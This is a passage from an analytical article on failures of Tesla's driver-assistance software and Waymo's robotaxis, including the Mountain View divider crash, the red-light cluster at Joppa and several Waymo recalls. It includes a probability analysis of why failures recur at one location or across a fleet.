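Such a method could plausibly help if it uses detail that the camera records but ordinary image processing discards. It couldn't recover detail from a pixel that has reached its limit, and it would help less in fog, which weakens contrast before the light reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of cars with the feature.

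The agency has also asked Tesla whether some of its public statements are accurate. For example, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla does state on its website that drivers must supervise the system, but in small print at the bottom of the page.

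NHTSA also requested the messages and test records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but we can't tell from it what Tesla's engineers found.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about photon counting, the radar document and the individual crashes. Outsiders may see little of the material. Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of an earlier response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In April 2026, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026),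 a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and software versions qualify as confidential because disclosure would harm the company competitively.

The investigation was still an engineering analysis in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) reports that Tesla released version 15 of FSD in November. The nine crashes involved older software, so they don't show how the new version performs in glare or fog.

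### People in the same conditions

People also see badly in glare and fog, as defenders of camera-based systems often point out, so it would be unfair to compare a car facing a low sun with a human driver at noon. NHTSA partly allows for this by counting only conditions that the car can't overcome. It notes that headlights can deal with darkness, wipers with ordinary rain, and exposure compensation with some light sources.

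A fair comparison puts people and cars in the same conditions. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a person misjudges the road 0.05% of the time in ordinary light and 0.5% of the time when facing a low sun. The person's average is 0.055%, slightly better than the classifier's 0.06%. But the classifier errs a fifth as often as the person in ordinary light and ten times as often in low sun. If the person took over whenever the sun was low, the combined rate would be 0.015%, about a quarter of either average.

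That calculation assumes the car always detects low sun and hands over in time. If it detects only half of the low-sun driving, the combined rate rises to 0.037%. The driver also has to be ready to take over. When a Tesla hit a parked police car at a motorway closure in California in October 2026, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends cautions that investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

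The argument that people also see badly is a problem for a supervised system, because the driver is the safeguard. Handing over adds little if the driver can barely see the road, and if it helps because the driver can see what the cameras can't, then the human is better in that condition. Digital Trends mentions a driver who said that FSD failed to slow for a moving train at a foggy railway crossing and that he swerved at the last moment. This is only one driver's own account, but it describes a hazard that he noticed and the software apparently didn't.

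### Slowing down and adding other sensors

A car that can't see far can drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. If it can detect an obstacle 40 metres away, takes half a second to react and can brake at only 4 m/s² on a slippery road, it must drive no faster than 16 m/s (58 km/h). This works in fog as long as detection improves at close range, but it works less well when glare hides an obstacle until the car is very close. Slowing sharply also risks a collision from behind, since the drivers following may be in the same fog. And the car can slow in time only if its software has detected that visibility is poor.

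Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through fog with little loss because the droplets are much smaller. Sun glare doesn't interfere with it either. But radar is poor at telling objects apart, and Uber's system first classified the pedestrian in Tempe as a vehicle. Lidar supplies its own light, so it depends much less on the sun, but fog scatters its infrared pulses much as it scatters visible light. Short-wave infrared (SWIR) cameras could help with glare, although like any camera they need light from the scene. Combining sensors gives less protection the more often they fail at the same time, and fog can impair cameras and lidar together.

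## Failures that recur at one place in Mountain View and Joppa

Unlike glare or fog, a lane divider is permanent, and a commuter may pass it every working day. If a car's software misreads the divider once, the driver needs to know how likely it is to misread it again the next morning. A fatal crash in Mountain View, California, and a group of red-light violations in Joppa, Maryland, both suggest that a failure at one place can recur there.

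### The crash in Mountain View

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work on US Highway 101 in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Autopilot is an older and simpler Tesla driver-assistance system than FSD. Its cruise control keeps a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead, and its Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. The driver was in the second lane from the left. In Mountain View, the leftmost lane splits off as an exit, and a gore, a paved triangle where nobody is meant to drive, separates it from the second lane. The gore has a white line along each side and is 192 metres long, widening to 5.3 metres at the far end, where a concrete barrier begins.

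The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) includes the car's data for the last ten seconds before the crash. The Tesla was following another car at about 105 km/h. Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, towards the gore, 5.9 seconds and 171 metres before impact. Two seconds later the Tesla was roughly in the middle of the gore. The other car had stayed in its lane, so the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate the Tesla from 100 km/h towards the 121 km/h the driver had set. The Tesla hit the end of the barrier at 114 km/h, and the driver died in hospital.

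The driver did not brake or steer. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate, because Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles, not the end of a barrier. The car was 114 metres from the barrier when it began to accelerate, which left enough room to stop. A car at 100 km/h needs about 62 metres, given the half-second delay and 8 m/s² of braking used in earlier examples.

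The NTSB couldn't establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. The line on the right side of the gore, which marked the edge of the Tesla's lane, was worn and faded along the first half. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost track of the lane, or had identified the stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The sun was shining towards the camera, but investigators who drove the route a few days later found only minor glare and could see the lines.

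If the engineers were right, a brief perception error may have had a lasting effect because it moved the car. Once the Tesla was in the gore, it had a white line on each side, as it would in a real lane. If the gore widens evenly, it reaches the width of the adjacent lanes about 66 metres before the barrier. Later frames could therefore have reinforced the error instead of correcting it. A test on recorded video would miss this effect, because the recorded car stays in its lane.

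### Earlier swerves and crashes at the divider

Four days before the crash, the driver texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the Route 85 exit. (The NTSB quotes a translation from Mandarin.) His family and a friend told investigators that the car had steered towards the gore there many times.

The car's data support at least part of this account. The NTSB examined 15 days of morning commutes and found two similar swerves, on 27 February and on 19 March, the day of the text message. Each time, Autosteer steered left and the driver, whose hands were on the wheel, steered back within two seconds. The data contained no GPS positions, so investigators inferred from his usual route and timing that both swerves happened near the gore.

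Two swerves in 15 mornings is a rate of 13%, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The investigators looked only at 9 to 10 a.m. on working days, so they may have missed other swerves. The rate per pass with Autopilot on would also be higher if the driver sometimes steered past the gore himself.

The swerves happened under different versions of the software. Tesla's version numbers give the year and week of release, and the version that a service centre installed on 12 March dates from the tenth week of 2018, after the first swerve. Tesla then tried 13 times to send the car another update, which changed how the software processed camera images, but the connection was too poor. The NTSB doesn't know whether Tesla's later software changes would have prevented the crash.

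Tesla said after the crash that Autopilot had handled this section of the highway tens of thousands of times without trouble, Electrek reported. That can be true even if the car swerved at the gore on one morning in eight. A swerve that the driver corrects in two seconds isn't counted as a crash, and cars farther to the right don't pass next to the gore. An average over all those trips is a poor measure of the risk to someone who drives past in the same lane at about the same time every morning.

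Human drivers also had trouble at this spot. On the night of 12 March, a 31-year-old man drove a Toyota Prius into the gore at more than 75 mph (121 km/h) and hit the crash attenuator, a device in front of the barrier that telescopes on impact to slow a car. He survived with injuries. The highway patrol failed to report the damage, and the attenuator was still crushed when the Tesla hit it 11 days later. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it in time.

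Vehicles had struck that attenuator at least five times in the three years before the Tesla crash, and one of those collisions was also fatal. Another vehicle hit it in May 2018. The attenuator needed more than twice as many repairs as any other at a left-hand exit in the district. The road layout therefore probably made the place dangerous for both human drivers and automated systems.

But the highway carries about 245,000 vehicles a day in both directions. If half of them go south, some 134 million passed the gore in those three years, or one collision per 27 million vehicles. Even if only a seventh of them used the lane next to the gore, the rate is one per four million. One Autopilot crash in tens of thousands of trips is a much higher rate. We shouldn't put too much weight on that comparison, because a single crash is a poor basis for a rate, particularly when we are looking at this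 place only because the crash happened there.

### The chance of a second failure

How much should one failure at a place raise our estimate of the next? Let *q* be the probability that a car fails in one encounter with a particular obstacle, and let *q* differ between obstacles. A car meets a randomly chosen obstacle twice under the same conditions. For a given obstacle, assume that the result of the first encounter has no influence on the second. The car then fails both times with probability *q*². Averaged over all obstacles, the probability of one failure is E[*q*] and the probability of two is E[*q*²], where E stands for the average. Dividing the second by the first gives

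P(failure again, after one failure) = E[*q*²]/E[*q*]

The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so we can also write this as

E[*q*] + Var(*q*)/E[*q*]

If all obstacles are equally difficult, the variance is zero and a first failure at one obstacle doesn't change the estimated chance of another failure there. If they differ in difficulty, a failure is evidence that this obstacle is one of the harder ones, so the chance of another failure there is higher than the average rate.

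Two hypothetical fleets both fail in one encounter in 1,000. In the first, the chance of failure, *q*, is 0.001 at every obstacle. In the second, *q* is 1 at one obstacle in 1,000 and zero at the rest. The average of *q*² is 0.000001 in the first fleet and 0.001 in the second. Dividing by the average of *q*, which is 0.001 in both fleets, gives the chance that one failure will be followed by another at the same obstacle. That chance is 0.1% in the first fleet and 100% in the second.

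A commuter who passes one obstacle 500 times a year would average half a failure a year in the first fleet, with a 61% chance of none and a 9% chance of two or more. In the second fleet, she would almost certainly have none, but with probability 0.001 she would have one every time she passed the obstacle, so her average would also be half a failure a year.

Real places probably fall between these two cases, as the Mountain View divider seems to. The table adds a third fleet, in which one obstacle in 100 causes a failure in a tenth of encounters with it. It shows results for 1,000 commuters in each fleet, each passing a different obstacle 500 times.

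| Fleet | Chance of failing again after one failure | Failures a year | Commuters with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.001 at every obstacle | 0.1% | 500 | 394 |
| *q* = 0.1 at one obstacle in 100 | 10% | 500 | 10 |
| *q* = 1 at one obstacle in 1,000 | 100% | 500 | 1 |

The expected harm is the same in each row if every failure is equally dangerous and nobody reacts to the first one. But a commuter who has just had a failure can't use the average rate to estimate the chance of another.

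The formula assumes that *q* at each place stays constant, but it can change as paint fades, the sun moves, or a car ahead gives the software something to follow. A new software version can change *q* everywhere at once. The formula also assumes that cars meet every obstacle equally often. For real roads, we would weight each obstacle by its number of encounters, so a bad junction on a main road would count for more than one on a farm track.

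### Red lights in Joppa

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. It is separate from the reduced-visibility investigation in the previous section. NHTSA's opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. About 2.9 million vehicles had FSD.

In most of the incidents, the car either went through a red light or drove into opposing traffic or the wrong way. For the red-light incidents, the agency had 18 complaints from drivers, one media report and six crash reports from Tesla. Four of the six crashes caused injuries.

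Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa. After working with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, NHTSA wrote that the problem "may be repeatable". It added that it understood Tesla had since acted to address the issue there. The agency did not publish the number of incidents at the junction or say what Tesla did.

If 25 incidents fell at random on 100,000 equally busy junctions, the chance that any two would share a junction would be about 0.3%, because there are 300 possible pairs and each has a one in 100,000 chance of matching. The real chance of a coincidence is higher, because more Teslas pass some junctions than others and a police force that has noticed one violation may look for more. Even so, a fault connected with the junction is a more natural explanation for a cluster like this than chance.

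The cars may have recognised the red light and still driven through it. According to the agency, at least some of the cars in the red-light incidents appeared to have stopped completely before driving on. This suggests that they had detected the red light, although they might have stopped for a car in front. The software could have confused the red light with a green light for another lane, or relied on a map that assigned the wrong signal to the lane, or the planner could have decided to go for some other reason. Any of these faults could recur at one junction. The cause isn't public, so Joppa is evidence of a failure tied to a place, but not necessarily of a failure in image classification.

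In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01*. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports that might be relevant. News of an investigation also prompts people to complain, so the increase doesn't show that the cars had become worse.

The request covers most of the information needed to tell these explanations apart. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It must state how the software classified the traffic light, whether that classification was correct, and whether it conflicted with the map. NHTSA also asks how FSD resolves such conflicts and whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Tesla must give the latitude, longitude and map version for every incident, so the agency could check for other junctions like the one in Joppa.

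The answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week before, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day, and NHTSA extended part of the deadline to 23 February (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek reported a second extension, to 9 March, for crash data such as video. After further extensions, the last part was due on 17 April, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) mentioned the investigation but gave no outcome.

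### Who meets the fault, and who can find it

A reproducible failure (one likely to recur when a car meets the same obstacle under the same conditions) puts most of the risk on a few people. In the last row of the table, one commuter has all 500 failures and the other 999 have none, so those 999 can honestly report that the system works perfectly. At a junction, the failure also endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who never chose to use the software and may not know which cars have it. Other cars that run the same software may fail at the same obstacle too.

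A driver can also learn to trust the system on roads where it works and then rely on it where it doesn't. In the middle fleet, a commuter at a bad obstacle has a 35% chance of ten passes in a row without a failure. Most people are right to be more confident after ten clean passes, because the chance of a failure on the next pass falls from 0.1% to about 0.035%. For the commuter at the bad obstacle, the chance is still 10%.

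A driver can know about a fault and still not be ready for it. The Mountain View driver had corrected the swerve before and had described it in a message to a friend. Phone records show that a game was active on his phone during his commute every morning that week, including the day he sent the message, but they don't show whether he was holding the phone. The NTSB included in the probable cause both the car's steering into the gore and the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. It also faulted how the car monitored his attention. On that kind of road, Autopilot gave its first warning only after three minutes without detecting his hands, and the final approach lasted six seconds.

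The same repeatability makes a fault easier to find and demonstrate. A driver can describe the place, a police officer can watch the junction, and an engineer can go there and record what the software does. If failures were random and occurred at a rate of one in 1,000, an engineer who returned to the site of a failure would almost certainly not see another.

Recurrence at one place also makes a repair easier to check. Suppose the Mountain View swerve really occurred on 13% of passes. If a repair did nothing, the chance of 21 passes in a row without a swerve would be about 5%, so about a month of clean passes on working days would be fairly good evidence that the repair worked. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 passes, the same standard requires almost 3,000 clean passes. If the failure occurs on every pass (*q* = 1), one clean pass is enough. These numbers hold only if the test passes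 reproduce the conditions of the failure, such as the lane and time of day.

Demonstrating a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. A Houston driver complained to NHTSA in 2024 that FSD drove through red lights and stopped at green ones. He said Tesla staff had seen this on a test drive with him but didn't want to fix it, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management. This is one customer's allegation, but if it is accurate, the fault was easy to reproduce. The complaint as quoted doesn't tie the fault to a particular junction, so the problem might have been with his car rather than a location.

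### Repairing a place or a type of failure

When a failure recurs at one place, a developer can fix it for that place alone or fix the type of failure behind it. At a junction, the local fix might be to correct a map entry or program the software to hand over to the driver before the car arrives. The broader fix is to change how the software interprets all junctions of that kind.

In a 2016 blog post, *Upgrading Autopilot*, Tesla described a plan to prevent unnecessary braking at particular locations. The company wanted its cars to brake for obstacles that the radar detected even if the camera didn't. But on radar, a bridge or an overhead sign can look like an obstacle on the road, especially where the road rises or dips, and the car would then brake unnecessarily. Tesla proposed that its cars first record the positions of these stationary objects without braking. If several cars drove safely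 past an object, Tesla would add its location to a geocoded whitelist, a list of places where cars could ignore the radar's warning.

The plan suited the problem in that bridges don't move. A false alarm that a bridge causes today will probably recur there tomorrow, and every car that passes safely adds evidence that the alarm is false. But the whitelist doesn't help the radar distinguish a bridge from a lorry, so each new bridge can cause false alarms until enough cars have driven under it. The list could also create a blind spot if a lorry stopped under a listed sign and the software couldn't separate the two reflections.

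A list like this works less well for missed detections. Cars can pass a harmless bridge many times while the software learns to ignore it, but the first sign of a missed obstacle may be a crash. Many obstacles are also temporary. In January 2018, two months before the Mountain View crash, a Tesla on Autopilot was following another car in Culver City, California, when that car changed lanes to go around a parked fire engine. The Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph (50 km/h). No map could have included the fire engine, which had stopped there because of a collision less than half an hour earlier.

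Similar failures can also happen far apart. In Williston, Florida, in May 2016, and in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, Teslas on Autopilot drove under the sides of semitrailers crossing the road, killing the Tesla drivers. In each case, the NTSB partly blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for not paying attention. A change to the map at Williston would not have helped the driver in Delray Beach.

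The repairs after the Mountain View crash were to both the road and the software. California repainted the lines and, in July 2018, added chevrons to the gore. Tesla told the NTSB that chevrons would not have changed what Autosteer did with the software the car had at the time, but that they might help later versions distinguish a gore from a lane. Tesla also revised how the software in all its cars predicts lanes. From June 2018, the software immediately alerted a driver whose hands were off the wheel if it detected unusual lane lines, or if there was no valid lane and no car ahead to follow.

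A repair at one place is quick and easy to check, and it protects the people who pass there, but it usually has little effect on the whole fleet. If the software always fails at 1,000 of a million equally busy obstacles and never at the rest, fixing it at one of the 1,000 lowers the average failure rate from 1,000 per million passes to 999. For a person who passes that obstacle every day, the repair prevents a failure every day. A general repair that works at half of the 1,000 obstacles lowers the average rate to 500 per million, and it can also help at places that nobody has reported yet.

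But a software change can also introduce failures where there were none. Ars Technica reported in March 2019 on a Tesla owner near Seattle whose car sometimes steered towards the divider at a left-hand exit on his commute. The swerve seemed to disappear after a software update but returned under later software, and he recorded it on video. If an update fixes the failures at all 1,000 bad obstacles but causes failures at 200 others, the average failure rate falls by 80%. Drivers who pass those 200 obstacles, though, meet a fault where they had every reason to trust the car.

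Testers need to drive at other junctions to find out which kind of repair a developer has made. If Tesla changed only the map for Joppa, the cars should stop correctly there but still fail at other junctions with the same arrangement of lanes and lights. If it fixed that type of failure more generally, the cars should improve at those junctions too, including ones the engineers didn't use while developing the repair. Testers would also need to repeat the drives after each update, both where the car used to fail and where it never did.

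## Two driverless taxis that hit the same towed truck

A moving obstacle can also cause the same failure at more than one point along its route. On 11 December 2023, two driverless taxis in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it along the street. Both taxis belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Unlike the Teslas described earlier, they had no driver on board to correct a mistake. They also had no passengers, and the collisions caused no injuries and little damage.

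### A pickup towed backwards

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a centre turning lane, pulling the pickup backwards. The pickup's front wheels were turned to one side, so it travelled at a constant angle to the tow truck, partly in the ordinary lane on the right. The first Waymo came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and a second Waymo hit the pickup several minutes later. Both taxis were going only slightly faster than the pickup.

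Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. A towed vehicle normally follows the tow truck, so the software may have predicted that this one would swing back into line and clear the lane. Waymo doesn't describe the predicted path, so this is only a plausible reading, but the recall report emphasizes that the pickup was "persistently not tracking behind" the tow truck.

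Neither account includes a missed detection or a wrong label. Scoring the detector frame by frame might have revealed no errors as either car approached, just as counting missed detections would have revealed almost none in Tempe. But the cause persisted from frame to frame, as it does with an unusual object, because the pickup stayed at an odd angle. It was still at that angle when the second car arrived.

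The second collision is unlikely to have been a coincidence. By February 2024, Waymo's cars had driven just over 10 million miles without a driver. Even if all 444 recalled cars had been driving at 20 mph (32 km/h), they would have covered only about 1,500 miles in the ten minutes after the first collision. If collisions like these happened at random, at a rate of two per 10 million miles, the chance of another in that distance would have been about one in 3,400. The repeat-failure formula from the previous section explains why the second collision was more likely than that. Here it applies to two cars instead of one commuter's two mornings.

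Waymo began installing a software update on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished by 12 January. Waymo says it rigorously tested and validated the update beforehand, but doesn't say how. A convincing test would vary the pickup's angle, its speed and how far it stuck out into the lane, because an update that handled only the Phoenix pickup would do little to prevent similar collisions.

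Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA five times before filing the recall in February 2024. The word "recall" is a little misleading, because Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated their software. The filing put the fault in the old software on the public record. Waymo's safety board decided to file even though the company considered the situation exceptionally rare and both collisions minor.

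### Failures shared across a fleet

Waymo's cars run the same software on much the same sensors. Given nearly the same input, they produce nearly the same output, so if one car fails to handle an obstacle, the next will often fail too. But a car that approaches from slightly farther left, or a minute later in different traffic, may avoid the failure.

Human lapses are mostly independent of each other. When one driver looks down at a phone, the driver behind is usually still paying attention. Some causes of error do affect many drivers, such as a confusing road layout, and the repeated crashes at the Mountain View divider are an example.

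Suppose workers close a lane with badly placed cones, one car from a fleet arrives every hour, and every car with the current software drives in. If the developer takes as long to update its fleet as Waymo did in Phoenix, all 216 cars that arrive in the first nine days enter the lane. The update then spreads evenly through the fleet over 23 days, so about half of the 552 cars that arrive in that time, or 276, still have the old software and enter too, for a total of 492. If 492 human drivers came instead, each with a separate one-in-1,000 chance of making the same mistake, we would expect about 0.5 mistakes, and the chance of two or more would be 9%.

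But the developer can reroute its cars before new software is ready. If it notices the first failure and does this within three hours, only three or four cars enter the lane. In Phoenix, a warning from the first car to the rest of the fleet might have reached the second car within minutes, which no software update could have done.

Sharing software also has an advantage, because a correction that works in one car should work in all of them, whereas warning one human driver about the cones doesn't help the next. But as a fleet grows, more cars can reach an obstacle before they receive the correction. The recall over the towed pickup covered 444 vehicles, and by November 2026 Waymo had 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Those cars are spread over more cities, so the number reaching any one obstacle hasn't grown tenfold.

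### Gates, chains and poles

The table lists five recalls for which Waymo reported how many events led to its decision. The vehicle counts include every car with the affected software.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | Fault | Known events |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Wrong prediction for a vehicle towed at an angle | 2 collisions |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions |
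| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on past a stopped school bus | 12 citations |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floods on faster roads | 1 vehicle |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | At least 13 entries |

The collisions with gates and chains happened between December 2022 and December 2024 and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded, so perception was at least partly the cause. A thin chain, like a distant object, gives the sensors little to detect. NHTSA cited seven of the collisions when it opened an investigation in May 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more.

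Waymo had already been working on the problem. It installed the software release that it counts as the remedy in its cars between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The last collision was on 11 December, during this rollout, so it doesn't prove that the remedy failed. Waymo claims only that the release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

In June 2024 Waymo filed another recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles. A summary, *Ads software error may cause crash*, describes the defect as a possible failure to avoid a pole or similar object. Waymo replaced the map as well as the software, so the remedy may have combined a general repair with changes at particular places.

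### School buses

Software updates can also give every car in a fleet the same fault. Waymo explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out, the software could classify the car as an obstruction and drive on. As in Phoenix, the mistake came from a prediction about another vehicle.

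Most of the fleet had the new release by mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in cases of Waymos passing school buses. They installed a fix in every car between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA had begun investigating in October, after a Waymo in Georgia stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off.

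According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, or roughly 18 million from mid-September to mid-November, so the 12 citations amount to one per 1.5 million miles. Very few of those miles were near a stopped school bus. If a car met one every 10,000 miles (an invented figure), there would have been 1,800 encounters, and about one in 150 would have led to a citation. The true failure rate would be higher, because not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

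The Austin school district alleged 19 illegal passes in a letter of 20 November. Five of them came after Waymo had told the district that the software was up to date, according to The Washington Times. Some of those cars may not yet have received the correction, which didn't reach the last cars until 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the correction sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

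But the passes continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026.

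At least one of the later passes had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, whether the bus's signals were active. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo. Human errors aren't always independent either, since a driver who sees others pass may follow them.

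### Floods and closed freeways

Waymo addressed two recalls in 2026 partly by keeping its cars away from situations they handled badly. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, slowed down and drove in. The car would have passed a test of perception. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company applied an interim remedy the same day, restricting when and where its cars could drive if fast roads were likely to flood.

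A month later, another unoccupied Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company halted service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already done so in San Antonio. The interim remedy covered only faster roads, so it may not have applied to the Atlanta one. One passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her taxi got into trouble in flood water three times on one trip. The first time, a customer service agent reversed the car out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed.

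The construction-zone failures came in clusters. On 19 April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into planned construction zones five times. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes, and the first car's error had not changed the software by the time the seventh arrived. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failures to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

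Waymo suspended freeway driving after the May incidents, began resuming it on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. In November, three Waymos entered an active construction zone on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. Another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called them an "imminent hazard" and noted that the incidents had recurred despite the corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states as well.

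On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other came after a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. If the software discarded the instruction at that point, this was another short gap in detection that had a lasting effect.

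### The case for the average

Waymo's recalls don't show that its cars injure more people than human drivers do. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". That would be a reduction of about 92%.

How much weight a ratio like this can bear depends on the number of crashes behind it. Suppose that human drivers would have had 60 such crashes over the same distance and the fleet had five. A count of five is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the fleet might have between five and 37 times fewer crashes. The range is wide, but even its low end would be a very good result. (These counts are illustrative, not Waymo's.)

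The human crash rates used for comparison also have to come from similar driving. Rates from motorways or the countryside would be a poor standard for a taxi in central Phoenix. Human crash data is also incomplete, because people don't report every minor crash. Waymo says it compares its cars with human drivers in the cities where it operates, but it is assessing its own product.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's analysis of federal data. It also reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. Both can be true because the number of crashes is the rate multiplied by the distance driven. If the rate fell in Los Angeles too, the distance driven there must have more than tripled. A falling rate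 is encouraging but doesn't by itself show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

If robotaxis really are safer than human drivers, there is a very strong case for judging them by their average injury rate. As with the commuters in the previous section, the expected number of injuries depends only on that rate and the distance driven, not on how the failures are distributed. Although only the defect is likely to make the news, a person who avoids an injury because a robotaxi replaced a tired driver benefits just as much as one who avoids it because an engineer removed a defect.

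This matters most when regulators decide whether to stop a fleet. Suppose the illustrative counts are rates per 100 million miles, and a single defect causes two of the fleet's five crashes. If the whole fleet stops for four weeks while engineers fix the defect, and people drive the eight million miles the fleet would have driven, we should expect 4.8 pedestrian injury crashes. If the fleet keeps driving with the defect, we should expect 0.4, of which the defect would cause 0.16. By this reasoning, a pause reduces injuries only in conditions where the fleet does worse than the drivers who would replace it.

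The same arithmetic supports repairing the defect, because that lowers the fleet's rate from five to three. A fleet can be twelve times better than human drivers and still have a fault that causes two-fifths of its remaining crashes. Waymo's safety board seems to have reasoned this way about school buses, deciding on a recall even after looking at how often human drivers pass them illegally.

The average also doesn't tell us much about who bears the risk. Children getting off a school bus gain little from a low crash rate on other streets if the cars keep driving past their bus. California's ban covers only freeways, so Waymo can still operate on other roads in the state. Whether the ban prevents injuries depends on how Waymos compare with human drivers on freeways, including in construction zones, and an average over all roads doesn't measure that.

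An average also describes only software that has already driven. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the release that made them drive past school buses followed in August, so those miles could not have revealed the fault. The record is good evidence about how Waymo develops and tests software, but each release can add a new fault that all the cars share.

### Rare situations that add up

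Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks companies are too quick to excuse incidents as edge cases. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. It might be an unfamiliar object or a new combination of familiar ones. For example, a car may have seen plenty of signs, poles and people, but a stop sign held by a construction worker requires different behaviour from one on a fixed post.

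He mainly argues that there are so many kinds of rare situation that their combined risk is large. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each of them once in a billion miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would meet any particular kind about once in ten years, but it would meet 20 rare situations every week. Fixing how the cars handle one kind would remove only one ten-thousandth of the problem.

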